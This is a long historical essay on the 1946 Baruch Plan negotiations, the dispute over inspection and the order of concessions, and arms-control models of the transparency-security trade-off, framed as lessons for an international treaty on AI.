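# The Baruch Plan's failure and what it implies for international control of AI

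## The 1946 proposals and how the negotiation ended

The Baruch Plan was a proposal for the international control of atomic energy that the United States presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it, asked governments to give an international authority control of every dangerous atomic activity, from mining uranium to making explosives. In exchange, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of the ones it had. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed its own plan, which called for banning the bomb first. The two sides negotiated for more than three years without agreeing on a treaty, and by the autumn of 1949 both had the bomb.

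In the 1940s, "international control" meant regulating atomic energy by treaty through an international body. People who worry about artificial intelligence have since adopted the phrase and studied the episode. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examined the years 1944 to 1951 because great powers then seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the country with the monopoly considered giving it up. Such cases are rare, and the next best one they could think of was aviation. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the result, so there may be more to learn from the steps along the way than from the outcome.

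### Why a monopoly made control urgent

When the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945, no other country had one. The men who ran the wartime project did not expect this monopoly to last. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American science during the war, and his deputy James Conant, a chemist, estimated that it would end in three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

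Zaidi and Dafoe recount that scientists around the world knew by the start of the war that a bomb was possible in theory, and that the news of Hiroshima led Moscow to speed up its existing project. The American government published the basic science in August 1945, withholding what it thought dangerous to release. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about a postwar arms race in 1944, before any bomb existed.

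The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States bargaining power that shrank every year. It also made the negotiation unusual, since only one side had bombs to give up.

On 15 November 1945, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, meeting in Washington, called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union joined the call in Moscow that December. On 24 January 1946, the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to exchange basic science, keep atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national armaments, and protect complying states through inspection and other safeguards. The Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) reprints these four tasks. The work was to proceed in separate stages, each building confidence for the next. The Assembly did not state which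 task came first, and the United States and the Soviet Union each read a different order into the text.

The Commission had twelve members, the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada, and decided by majority vote. But its reports went to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block a substantive decision with a veto. The Americans could therefore win every vote in the Commission and still fail to get an agreement.

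### Four plans in eight months

Zaidi and Dafoe list seven schemes for international control proposed between July 1944 and June 1946. Four of them led to the quarrel at the United Nations.

Bush drew up the earliest of these in November 1945, shortly before the Washington meeting. He proposed to begin with the steps that required the smallest concessions and to learn from each whether the next was safe. Governments would start by sharing basic science through a United Nations body. Inspectors would then gradually gain access to laboratories and plants in every country. States would commit only at the end to using their fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb) solely for peaceful purposes. Nations would keep owning their plants throughout.

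The General Assembly's resolution kept the idea of stages, but even the American delegation did not agree on what the word meant before the Soviet side had a say. In the State Department's published papers for 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the bomb project, tells his colleagues that it could mean either dealing with the atomic bomb before other weapons or introducing control of any one weapon step by step. Admiral Turner then points out another confusion, between building the new authority by stages and having the Commission do its own work by stages.

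The second plan came from the State Department. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, and Acheson turned to a board of five consultants for the technical work. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the board. Another member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three came from industry. The board completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) on 16 March. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

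The consultants concluded that a ban policed only by inspectors would not hold while nations kept running their own mines and plants. They proposed transferring the dangerous work to an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that turned them into bomb material. Nations could keep harmless work, such as research and medical uses, under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a plant's owner intended, because any plant making bomb material outside the Authority's control would already be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, everyone would see it and the others would have plants within reach too. The consultants relied on this early warning and proposed no punishments or changes to the veto.

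Baruch took this scheme to the Commission's first meeting, in New York, on 14 June. The speech, which stands in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), has a good deal of scripture and thunder in it, but the plan itself runs to fourteen fairly dry points. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of all atomic work that could threaten world security, and power to inspect and license the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know more than any would-be cheat. The treaty would name the offences:

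- possessing or using a bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing the Authority's property, or a plant it had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with its work;
- running dangerous projects without a licence.

These violations would carry penalties as immediate and certain as the parties could make them, and no permanent member could use its veto to shield an offender. Baruch proposed that the United States give up its bombs only after an effective system of control, including punishments, was in operation. Manufacture would then stop, the existing bombs would be disposed of, and the Authority would receive the full know-how.

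Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, spoke on 19 June. He read out a draft convention rather than replying to Baruch point by point. Under it, states would promise never to use atomic weapons, to forbid making or storing them, and to destroy all stocks within three months. The three months would run from the day the convention entered into force, according to the draft as Gromyko quoted it at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Each state would also pass laws within six months setting severe penalties for violators. Gromyko also proposed one committee on exchanging scientific information and another on preventing harmful uses, which would look into policing and sanctions. That evening the Australian Delegation to the United Nations reported in a cable home, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), that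 he had stressed unanimity without dealing with the veto outright, and that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had all spoken in support of Baruch.

| | Bush (November 1945) | Acheson-Lilienthal (March 1946) | Baruch (14 June 1946) | Gromyko (19 June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Nations keep their plants | Authority controls uranium and thorium and runs all dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; looser "dominion" over ores | Nations keep their plants |
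| **Inspection** | International inspectors, admitted gradually | A supplement to ownership, aimed mainly at hidden mines and plants | Much the same, with guaranteed access for the Authority's staff | None in the draft convention; a committee would study policing |
| **Stages** | Science, then inspection, then a peaceful-use pledge | Step-by-step transfer of knowledge and plants; no date for ending bomb production | Control and penalties work first; then the United States gives up its bombs | Ban first; stocks destroyed within three months |
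| **Veto** | No provision | No provision | No veto to protect a violator | Unanimity of the great powers stays |
| **Punishment** | No provision | None; relies on warning time | Swift, certain penalties fixed in the treaty | National criminal law; sanctions through the Security Council, as Gromyko explained in July |

### What Baruch changed

Truman had named Baruch to the post in March, the month the consultants finished. Over the spring, Baruch and his associate John Hancock reworked the consultants' scheme. Documents listed in the State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations* show that Baruch sought advice widely, exchanging letters with the consultants and hearing from General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the heads of the army and the navy. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the result as the consultants' proposals combined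 with Baruch's own views.

The Baruch Plan kept the core of the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme, in which an Authority would run the dangerous plants and spread them around the world. Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations, which he wanted to exempt from the veto. He told the Commission that punishment lay at the heart of the security system, and that the United States would give up its bombs only after the penalties were in place. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had asked for neither the penalties nor this condition.

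Baruch also proposed weaker control of raw materials. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had called for the Authority to own the ores or control them by lease. Baruch instead proposed "dominion" over them, in a form that would vary by deposit, with as little interference as possible in existing private, corporate and state arrangements. He was also less optimistic about denaturing, the hope that chemists could adulterate nuclear fuel so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it, and he thought the public had overestimated it.

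These differences are easy to overstate, because a Soviet government that disliked foreigners owning plants on its territory would have disliked the March version too. But the consultants had left the veto out of the debate, and after 14 June it was the most prominent issue.

### From the speeches to the vote

Herbert Evatt of Australia, the Commission's first chairman, tried to find common ground in a small group that met five times in early July. He came back with three unresolved questions: whether a treaty should ban the bomb by itself or only as part of a general plan of control, what controls such a plan needed, and how those controls would fit with the existing United Nations. The first question was the whole difference between Gromyko and Baruch, and three weeks of talks had not narrowed it.

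According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed session at the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that any sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. On 31 July the main working group, Committee 2, was stuck and asked for a technical report on whether effective control was possible at all.

The scientists met almost daily through August. On 26 September they unanimously adopted a cautiously worded conclusion that they found no basis in the available facts for supposing that effective control was technically unfeasible. The Soviet member voted for it with the reservation that the facts were limited and incomplete, a fair objection because the Americans were keeping most of them secret. From mid-October the delegates worked through the production chain, from uranium mines to reactors, and identified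 the safeguards each step would need. They had a draft by 13 December. The agreement reached during this period, the most productive of the negotiation, was on engineering.

Baruch meanwhile wanted a decision. The Commission's membership would change at the end of the year, along with the Security Council's, and in November the delegates had resolved to report by 31 December. On 5 December Baruch introduced a resolution containing his main principles. Gromyko withdrew from the debate on 17 December, saying he needed more time. Ten days later the working committee settled nearly all of the draft report without him, but it could not settle the passage on the veto, particularly the words "by veto or otherwise".

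The U.N. commission adopted the Baruch Plan on the afternoon of 30 December 1946, at Lake Success, outside New York. Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, for the *New York Herald Tribune*, that Gromyko agreed the control and inspection bodies should decide their daily business by majority where appropriate. But he would not accept an exception to the veto when the Security Council voted on sanctions. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, then dropped the idea. Poland's delegate wanted the five great powers to agree first.

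Some later accounts wrongly place this vote in the Security Council, or date it to 31 December, the date on the report. Kihss was there, and his article is clear about both the forum and the day. *Disarmament Negotiations*, a later American government chronology, gives the same day.

The ten votes could do little in this forum. Baruch's motion was only to adopt the draft as the Commission's report and send it on, so no government took on any obligation by voting for it. Time, which counted 82 meetings in 28 weeks, pointed out that the next two steps would require unanimity. Kihss was more hopeful. He called the day a triumph for the American plan and said the veto over punishment was the only major point still in dispute. His own article suggests otherwise. That same morning Gromyko had again demanded an early convention banning the bomb, while the report would ban it only as part of an all-embracing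 treaty on control. The two sides had disagreed about this since June.

### Deadlock, and a second atomic power

In February 1947 Gromyko told the UN Security Council (1947) that the Commission's work had been useful because it clarified the attitude of individual states. The Council resolved nothing and in March sent the problem back to the Commission. The Soviet Union submitted proposals on control in June, and the Commission sent the Council a second report in September, but the Council again took no decisive action. In May 1948 the Commission issued its third report. This time, as Wu recounts, the negotiators admitted that they had reached a stalemate, and they recommended suspending the talks.

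Before the UN Security Council on 16 June 1948, Gromyko described the Baruch Plan as an international trust under American control, in which American monopolies would command as they saw fit. He still insisted that a ban come before control, arguing that the only purpose of control was to carry out the ban. Six days later, at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), a resolution approving the third report failed. The Council then voted nine to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining, to send all three reports to the General Assembly. Even this led to an argument about whether forwarding documents was a matter of substance, and so open to a veto.

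The Assembly pressed for more talks, and they continued for a while. But after the Truman Doctrine, the Marshall Plan and the Berlin blockade, it is hard to see how a committee at Lake Success could have reached an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had already given up whatever hope it had for the talks. If they are right, nearly all of the negotiation took place after that point.

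The Commission was still passing resolutions on 29 July 1949, as the UN General Assembly's *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) shows. On 29 August the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly after four years, the upper end of what Bush and Conant had expected. The talks stopped in November.

### Three questions for any plan of control

Apart from issues specific to uranium and the negotiators' personalities, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle questions that anyone drafting an AI treaty would also have to answer, with data centres in place of separation plants.

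One problem is that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating also see much else, and the inspected state has to accept that they will learn it. Another is the order of concessions. Baruch wanted working controls before the United States gave up any bombs, while Gromyko wanted the bombs gone within three months. Either order left one side exposed while it waited for the other. The last problem is who can block a response to a violation. In 1946, any of five governments could have done so with a veto. Under a treaty between two AI powers, either one might be able to do so by refusing to act.

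## The dispute over inspection

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report first considered the idea most people started with in the winter of 1945–46, that nations would promise not to build atomic weapons and an international agency would send inspectors to check. The report's five consultants studied this idea in some detail and unanimously rejected it as a sole safeguard. The American position at the United Nations rested on their reasons, and in 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a scheme much like the one they had rejected.

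### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

Peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps. A reactor built for heat or power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If a treaty let every nation run such reactors but forbade the bomb, an inspector who found a reactor would not have found a violation. He would need to know what the government intended to do with the plutonium, and instruments can't measure intent. Barnard and colleagues concluded that such a treaty would ultimately depend on each government's promise, and that fear of a surprise attack would soon destroy confidence in a rival's promise.

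An agency could try to compensate by watching everything. The consultants cited an estimate that a single government-run diffusion plant, which separates bomb-grade uranium from the rest, would need 300 inspectors. Besides checking accounts and instruments, the inspectors would have to question employees of every rank and track where the country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. They would also learn trade secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find such inspection as obnoxious as anyone else would.

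The inspectors would also have to be experts. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, so the agency would need to know at least as much as the people trying to fool it, in a field that was changing every year. Such experts would be hard to recruit, because a physicist able to recognise a new way of enriching uranium would rather work on inventing one. The consultants thought police work of this kind would attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, and they called the motive it offered inspectors "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

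Their last argument was that a government might sign in good faith and still cheat, out of fear that its neighbour was cheating. Inspectors asking pointed questions inside a country would feed that fear, and sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it.

The argument about staffing has weakened over time, since international agencies have recruited competent nuclear inspectors for decades. The argument about intent is much harder to answer, because better inspectors do not help. If an activity is forbidden because of its purpose, and the same machine serves permitted and forbidden purposes, then even an inspector with perfect access can learn only that a government could build a bomb and has not yet begun.

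### Making the operation itself the violation

The consultants' solution was to give the Atomic Development Authority a monopoly on dangerous work. A government that opened a uranium mine would then immediately be in violation, whatever it said the ore was for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light", and an inspector would only have to establish that it existed.

This worked on paper because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and as far as geologists knew, it occurred in high concentrations only under special conditions. Thorium could supplement it but needed uranium to get started. The Authority could therefore concentrate on a limited number of places. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly more difficult if someone could extract atomic energy from clay or iron.

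The consultants also argued that a secret programme would be too big to hide. A government might camouflage one mine or one plant, but to build a worthwhile number of bombs it would have to hide the whole chain from the mine to the finished weapon.

Ownership was also supposed to make the remaining inspection less unpleasant. The Authority could choose production methods that were easy to audit and leave awkward ore deposits in the ground. Its engineers would visit licensed power reactors to give technical help and would observe them during those visits. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court of Justice, which could ask the government to let inspectors in. The consultants expected no large-scale inspection apart from the control of raw materials.

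That exception was large, because the Authority's geologists would survey the whole world for uranium and thorium. The consultants hoped the survey would narrow as the geologists ruled out regions, but they wanted a permanent right to return to any region when knowledge improved. The timing of the survey became a separate dispute, over the order of concessions. The plan therefore needed fewer inspectors, but it replaced them with foreign geologists, mine managers and reactor engineers who would stay permanently. An American businessman might find a resident engineer less offensive than an inspector, but Stalin's government may not have seen a difference.

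### Denaturing

An Authority that owned every dangerous plant could easily end up owning the whole atomic industry. The consultants wanted to avoid that and hoped to leave nations a real share of the work, including power stations. They relied on denaturing, in which the Authority would mix its uranium-235 or plutonium with something that left it usable as reactor fuel but useless, by any method then known, for an effective bomb. The Authority would then lease the denatured fuel to national power stations.

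Barnard and colleagues calculated that this would allow about half of all atomic power to be in national hands, because every kilowatt from a safe national reactor would require roughly another kilowatt from the dangerous plants that made its fuel. They estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one large reactor would need perhaps two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons, which would give other governments that long to react. It would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturant (a difficult process requiring its own plant), and build the bombs.

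Baruch's later doubts about denaturing were sound, and the report itself gives the reasons. Chemists and engineers could remove the denaturant. This would take a large effort, but the plants could be smaller than the wartime ones. The consultants also wrote that advances "which do not appear to be in principle impossible" might make denatured material usable in weapons.

Denaturing proved more effective for uranium than for plutonium. Uranium-235 diluted with enough ordinary uranium is useless for a bomb until somebody enriches it again, which is hard. The available denaturant for plutonium is another form of plutonium, which gives off stray neutrons and tends to set the bomb off too early. This makes a weapon less reliable and harder to design but does not prevent one, and in 1962 the United States exploded a test device made with reactor-grade plutonium. No denaturant, then, could make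 plutonium safe in a national power programme. The consultants had said that the line between safe and dangerous work would move. In this case it moved so that the Authority would have to own more, just when the Soviet government was objecting that it would own too much.

### What the technical committee settled

In September 1946, the scientists on what Wu calls the Scientific and Technical Committee reported that they saw no technical obstacle to effective control. They had followed uranium from the mine through the refinery, the reactor and the separation plant to the bomb, asking at each step how somebody might steal material or run a secret operation.

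The committee did not discuss whether control was politically feasible and recommended no particular system, so the Soviet and American members could both sign. Supporters of national plants with visiting inspectors and supporters of international ownership could both accept every word. The consultants had already written in March that their case against inspection was mainly political and organisational, so a favourable technical finding did not answer it. The committee showed that physics did not rule out a treaty, but it could not determine how many foreigners the Soviet Union would have to admit, or whether it would admit them.

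### The Soviet objection, and the offer of June 1947

Gromyko made the objection most fully to the Security Council in March 1947. He argued that unlimited inspection would mean unlimited interference in a country's economic life and internal affairs. The control body would decide by majority vote, he said, and the Soviet Union would not let a majority whose goodwill it could not count on decide the fate of its economy. He had a point about the voting, because the United States had won every important vote in the Commission.

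The military worry was at least as serious. A survey of Soviet uranium would reveal the location of the ore and of the roads, railways and factories around it. In 1947 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it needed such information to choose targets. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Soviet security at the time of Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial photography depended on hiding Soviet weakness from the Americans. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the 1940s, when the Soviet Union had no bomb for most of the talks.

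It is hard to document how far this worry drove Soviet policy, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written relatively little about the Soviet side of the negotiation. A less sympathetic explanation for the refusal, compatible with the first, is that the Soviet government was building a bomb and did not want anyone to stop it.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered inspection, which its 1946 draft had left out. The new proposals would create an International Control Commission with its own inspectors, who would periodically visit atomic mines and plants, examine their records and check their stocks. If they suspected a violation, they could carry out a special investigation. Governments would keep their mines and plants. The Commission could make recommendations to them and to the Security Council, but it could not run the facilities itself.

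The Western majority rejected this proposal in the spring of 1948 as technically inadequate. Its objections follow closely from the consultants' argument of two years before. Periodic inspectors could miss whatever happened between visits, and a plant that made bomb material for an hour would look the same afterwards as one that did not. Special investigations required a prior suspicion, so they were poorly suited to finding plants nobody had heard of. Above all, every dangerous plant would stay in national hands, so inspectors would again have to judge intent. The General Assembly sided with the majority at its third session. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission's *International control of atomic energy and the prohibition of atomic weapons* (1949) records that the Assembly approved the Commission's recommendations as "the necessary basis" for effective control.

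The majority was probably right that the 1947 scheme could not have supported the complete abolition of atomic weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter enormously when nobody else has any. But Gromyko had now accepted inspectors in principle, and later nuclear agreements left plants under national control and sent inspectors to them, much as he proposed.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

The 1947 dispute is an example of a problem that political scientists have since studied in general terms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arms are expensive and that two rivals could in principle skip an arms race by agreeing to the settlement it would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom allow them.

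Their answer is the transparency-security trade-off. Inspection that reveals whether a state is arming may also reveal how to defeat it. They build this into a model with two states, a monitor and a state that might arm. (I will not do justice to the proofs, is what an honest lecturer would say at this point, but the structure is simple enough.)

The two states divide something of value in every round, indefinitely. The monitor can offer a division, or it can end the bargaining by attacking or by building up its own arms. If it makes an offer, the other state chooses whether to allow inspections, then accepts or refuses. A state that accepts may also secretly invest in a new weapon, which costs k and succeeds in any one round with probability λ. The monitor detects an investment with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are inside, and there are no false alarms.

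Coe and Vaynman's result depends on the assumption that opening up to inspection never improves a state's prospects in a conflict and never worsens the monitor's. Their reason is that inspectors may learn where the targets are.

Without a deal, the state stays closed and invests in a new weapon, because having one would force the monitor to offer it more. The monitor either tolerates this or responds with force or more arms. Both sides would gain from avoiding this waste, and S is the total they would save. A deal has to pass two tests.

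The *transparency requirement* is that cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here δ is how much a state values the next round compared with this one, W is what the arming state can expect once it has the weapon, and V is what it can expect if the monitor catches it. The right-hand side is the gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the loss of the deal's benefits, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon succeeds and everybody sees it or because the monitor catches the attempt first. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which rises with the advantage a hidden weapon would bring.

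Sometimes spies and satellites reach that minimum on their own, and the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. If not, they need inspectors, and then the *security requirement* applies:

1 + δM(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)U] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M(τ) is what the monitor could get from a conflict while its inspectors are inside, and U is what the other state could expect if it threw them out and its weapon then failed. The right-hand side is the total to be divided. The deal must be able to give each side at least as much as it could get by walking out. As inspection becomes more intrusive, M rises, and eventually the monitor would rather use what it has learned than give the other state what the deal requires. This sets a maximum for τ. If deterring cheating takes a τ above that maximum, no level of inspection suits both sides and there is no deal.

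In an invented example, δ is 0.9, so the whole stream of rounds is worth 10. A round of secret work lowers the other state's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. In a war today the monitor would get 4.5 and the other state 4, but with the new weapon the other state could expect 9. Spies detect nothing, and each ten percentage points of detection by inspectors shifts 0.05 of the war's value to the monitor. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the monitor detects it about 54 per cent of the time, and no amount of inspection is unsafe, so a deal is possible. If inspections are more revealing, so that the same ten points shift 0.2, the monitor's stronger position leaves less with which to reward compliance, and the detection rate needed rises to about 74 per cent. But any rate above roughly 31 per cent is unsafe, so no deal is possible, even though the two states want one as much as before.

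In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was and however little they trusted each other. Coe and Vaynman conclude that distrust by itself does not explain arms races. The trade-off between showing compliance and revealing other information is worse for secretive states, where the press reports little and the army or the security police run the sites that inspectors need to see.

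Their best example is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office both hid his weapons programmes and guarded his life, so inspectors searching it for weapons would also learn how to attack him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to the office and to the presidential palaces. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but investigators found none after the 2003 invasion.

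The evidence from the 1920s and 1930s is less dramatic but a closer parallel to the Baruch Plan, since several great powers were negotiating about their main weapons. They agreed without inspectors to limit battleships, which anyone could see under construction, but reached no agreement on armies and aircraft, which would have needed inspectors. The British feared that inspectors would reveal how little Britain had in its stores.

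Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the races were, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They also chose the cases themselves. Their model assumes that a bargain exists which would benefit both sides, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* sensibly objects that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

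### Vaynman and Volpe on the technology

The trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) tries to identify which ones, using two properties of a technology.

One factor is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship does not look like a freighter, but a reactor making plutonium for bombs can look exactly like one making electricity. Distinguishability depends on the technology's size and shape, how a country develops and deploys it, and how quickly the country can convert civilian equipment to military use. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike.

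The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who comes to see a widely used technology also sees much of what surrounds it, so greater integration makes each visit more dangerous to the host. The two properties correspond fairly closely to the minimum and the maximum in the earlier model.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 military technologies on both properties. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes to compare with the record of arms control.

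| Military and civilian uses | Role in army and economy | Episodes | Examples | Arms control record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970; early satellites | Agreements, with few problems of detection or exposure |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; rockets before 1970 | Several agreements, narrow in scope or with intrusive inspection |
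| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, with no inspectors or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 | Almost none; the treaty on biological weapons has major verification problems |

The pattern matches the prediction, but two of the four groups are very small, and people could disagree about whether a technology is "hard to tell apart". The data also exclude mere components of weapons, such as microprocessors, which limits what can be concluded from them about AI chips.

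The lesson of missile control depends on how its history is interpreted. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in limiting missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman, writing with Volpe, argues that the rockets themselves had changed, because military missiles had moved into underground silos while space launchers stayed on open pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. The explanations are compatible, but they would lead a negotiator to different remedies, either improving satellites or persuading the other side to keep its military and civilian equipment separate.

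### How well the theory fits 1946

Coe and Vaynman's model fits the 1946 negotiation well in several respects, although they do not analyse the Baruch Plan. Their Cold War evidence begins with a 1951 report in which the CIA weighed the value of catching Soviet concealment against the risk of exposing American secrets. The earliest Soviet statement of the problem that they cite dates from 1959.

The Americans needed a very high level of detection because they were proposing to go down to zero bombs, and the first few bombs in a disarmed world would be worth more than any later ones. They had no satellites and could see little inside the Soviet Union without permission. Soviet atomic sites also held many other secrets. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's long-time police chief, supervised the project and used prisoners for much of the labour, so a geologist inspecting a uranium mine might have come across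 a labour camp. The model predicts no deal when, as here, the minimum inspection one side needs is high and the maximum the other will accept is low.

The Americans faced the trade-off too. The UN's scientists lacked the information needed just to discuss the plan, but Dean Acheson's committee estimated that releasing it could shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

The 1946 case fits the model less well in one respect. In the model a rival does the inspecting, whereas in 1946 it would have been an international Authority. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying, but only if both sides trusted it. Gromyko's complaint about a hostile majority showed that he did not trust the Authority.

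The work on technology is harder to reconcile with the plan's failure. Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology from 1945 to 2020 as narrow in use, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. They expect states to accept intrusive inspection of such technology, as many eventually did. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage but not about exposing the rest of their defences, because inspecting a civilian reactor reveals little about an army. If the classification is right for 1946, the technology cannot explain why the Soviet Union refused inspection. Vaynman and Volpe do say that they are isolating one influence among many.

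I think the scope of the American plan explains more of the difference. A civilian power station in West Germany was a fenced site with a known purpose. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have searched for uranium throughout the Soviet Union, run the mines, and owned the plants that used the uranium.

In the model's terms, international ownership made cheating easier to recognise, so inspectors needed to see less, but it also exposed far more of the inspected country to foreigners. The Soviet offer of 1947 protected that country's secrets but gave up much of the ability to detect a violation. Nobody found out whether an arrangement between the two would have satisfied both governments, because by the time Gromyko accepted inspectors at all, the majority would accept nothing less than ownership.

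## The dispute over who gives up what first

Even if the two governments had agreed on how many foreigners would enter the Soviet Union and what they could look at, they would still have had to agree on the order of steps. The Americans wanted the Authority's people working inside the Soviet Union before they gave up any bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs gone before they let anyone in. Whichever government moved first would have had to trust the other to follow.

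### The American order

Before the talks began, both governments had accepted the word "stages", which would let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process. The word came from the Washington declaration of November 1945, and the Americans pressed for it again in Moscow that December. According to Wu, the Soviet government agreed mainly in exchange for a close tie between the new Commission and the Security Council, where it could use its veto to block enforcement.

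Lilienthal's consultants did not want to draw up a schedule. The first draft of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report named only one early step, a survey of raw materials, because the Authority could not control ore it had not found. Acheson's committee sent the draft back for more detail on the stages. Bush argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so bringing in control all at once would leave the Soviet side stronger. Groves wanted the stages spelled out as far as possible, to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Acheson thought the Authority should go on to the next phase if everyone was "playing pool" after the first, and stop if somebody had shown bad faith.

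The consultants disliked all this. They had no illusions about the Soviet government, but they thought writing distrust into the plan was bad tactics. They gave in partly because someone else would have written the section if they had refused.

Under the resulting sequence, the Authority would begin with the world's uranium and thorium. Inspection and the transfer of plants would follow, and the United States would hand over technical information as the Authority became ready to use it. The United States could withhold knowledge of weapons until the Authority was ready to research them, and it would give up its bombs last. According to Acheson's covering letter, the United States did not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began operating. It would have to stop at "some stage", which the American government would choose later.

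The consultants also reassured American readers that a breakdown would do them little harm. All the operating plants would be in the United States during the transition, and the information released early would include almost none of the practical know-how. These were good arguments for the Senate, but a reader in Moscow could conclude from the same pages that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have the bombs and the factories, and would also have learned where the Soviet uranium was.

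| | American order (1946) | Soviet order (June 1946) | Soviet offer (autumn 1948) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Authority surveys uranium and thorium and takes control of them | Treaty bans the bomb; stocks destroyed within three months | Treaties on the ban and on control take effect together |
| **Next** | Inspection; plants and information pass to the Authority in steps | National laws against violators within six months | Control body recruits inspectors and starts periodic visits |
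| **Last** | United States gives up its bombs | International controls, once committees have worked them out | No further step |
| **Bomb-making meanwhile** | Continues until a date nobody had set | Stops at once | Stops at once |
| **Who is exposed while waiting** | Soviet Union | United States | United States, until inspectors are at work |

Baruch added little detail about what the United States would give up and when. He told the Commission that control would come in successive stages, which the treaty would set out. The United States then said in a memorandum that the treaty should also specify when, and on what conditions, national possession of atomic weapons would become illegal. Neither this memorandum nor the next one proposed a date or a condition.

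The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation to the Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), which records a discussion with senior American officers, shows that the delegation still had no schedule ten weeks after Baruch's speech. Admiral Turner pointed out on 22 August that the United States had not definitely committed to destroying its bombs and had only proposed to dispose of them at a late stage under a treaty. The public seemed to believe otherwise, which he thought might be dangerous. General Ridgway's understanding was that the United States would dispose of the bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith through every stage. Groves estimated that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped.

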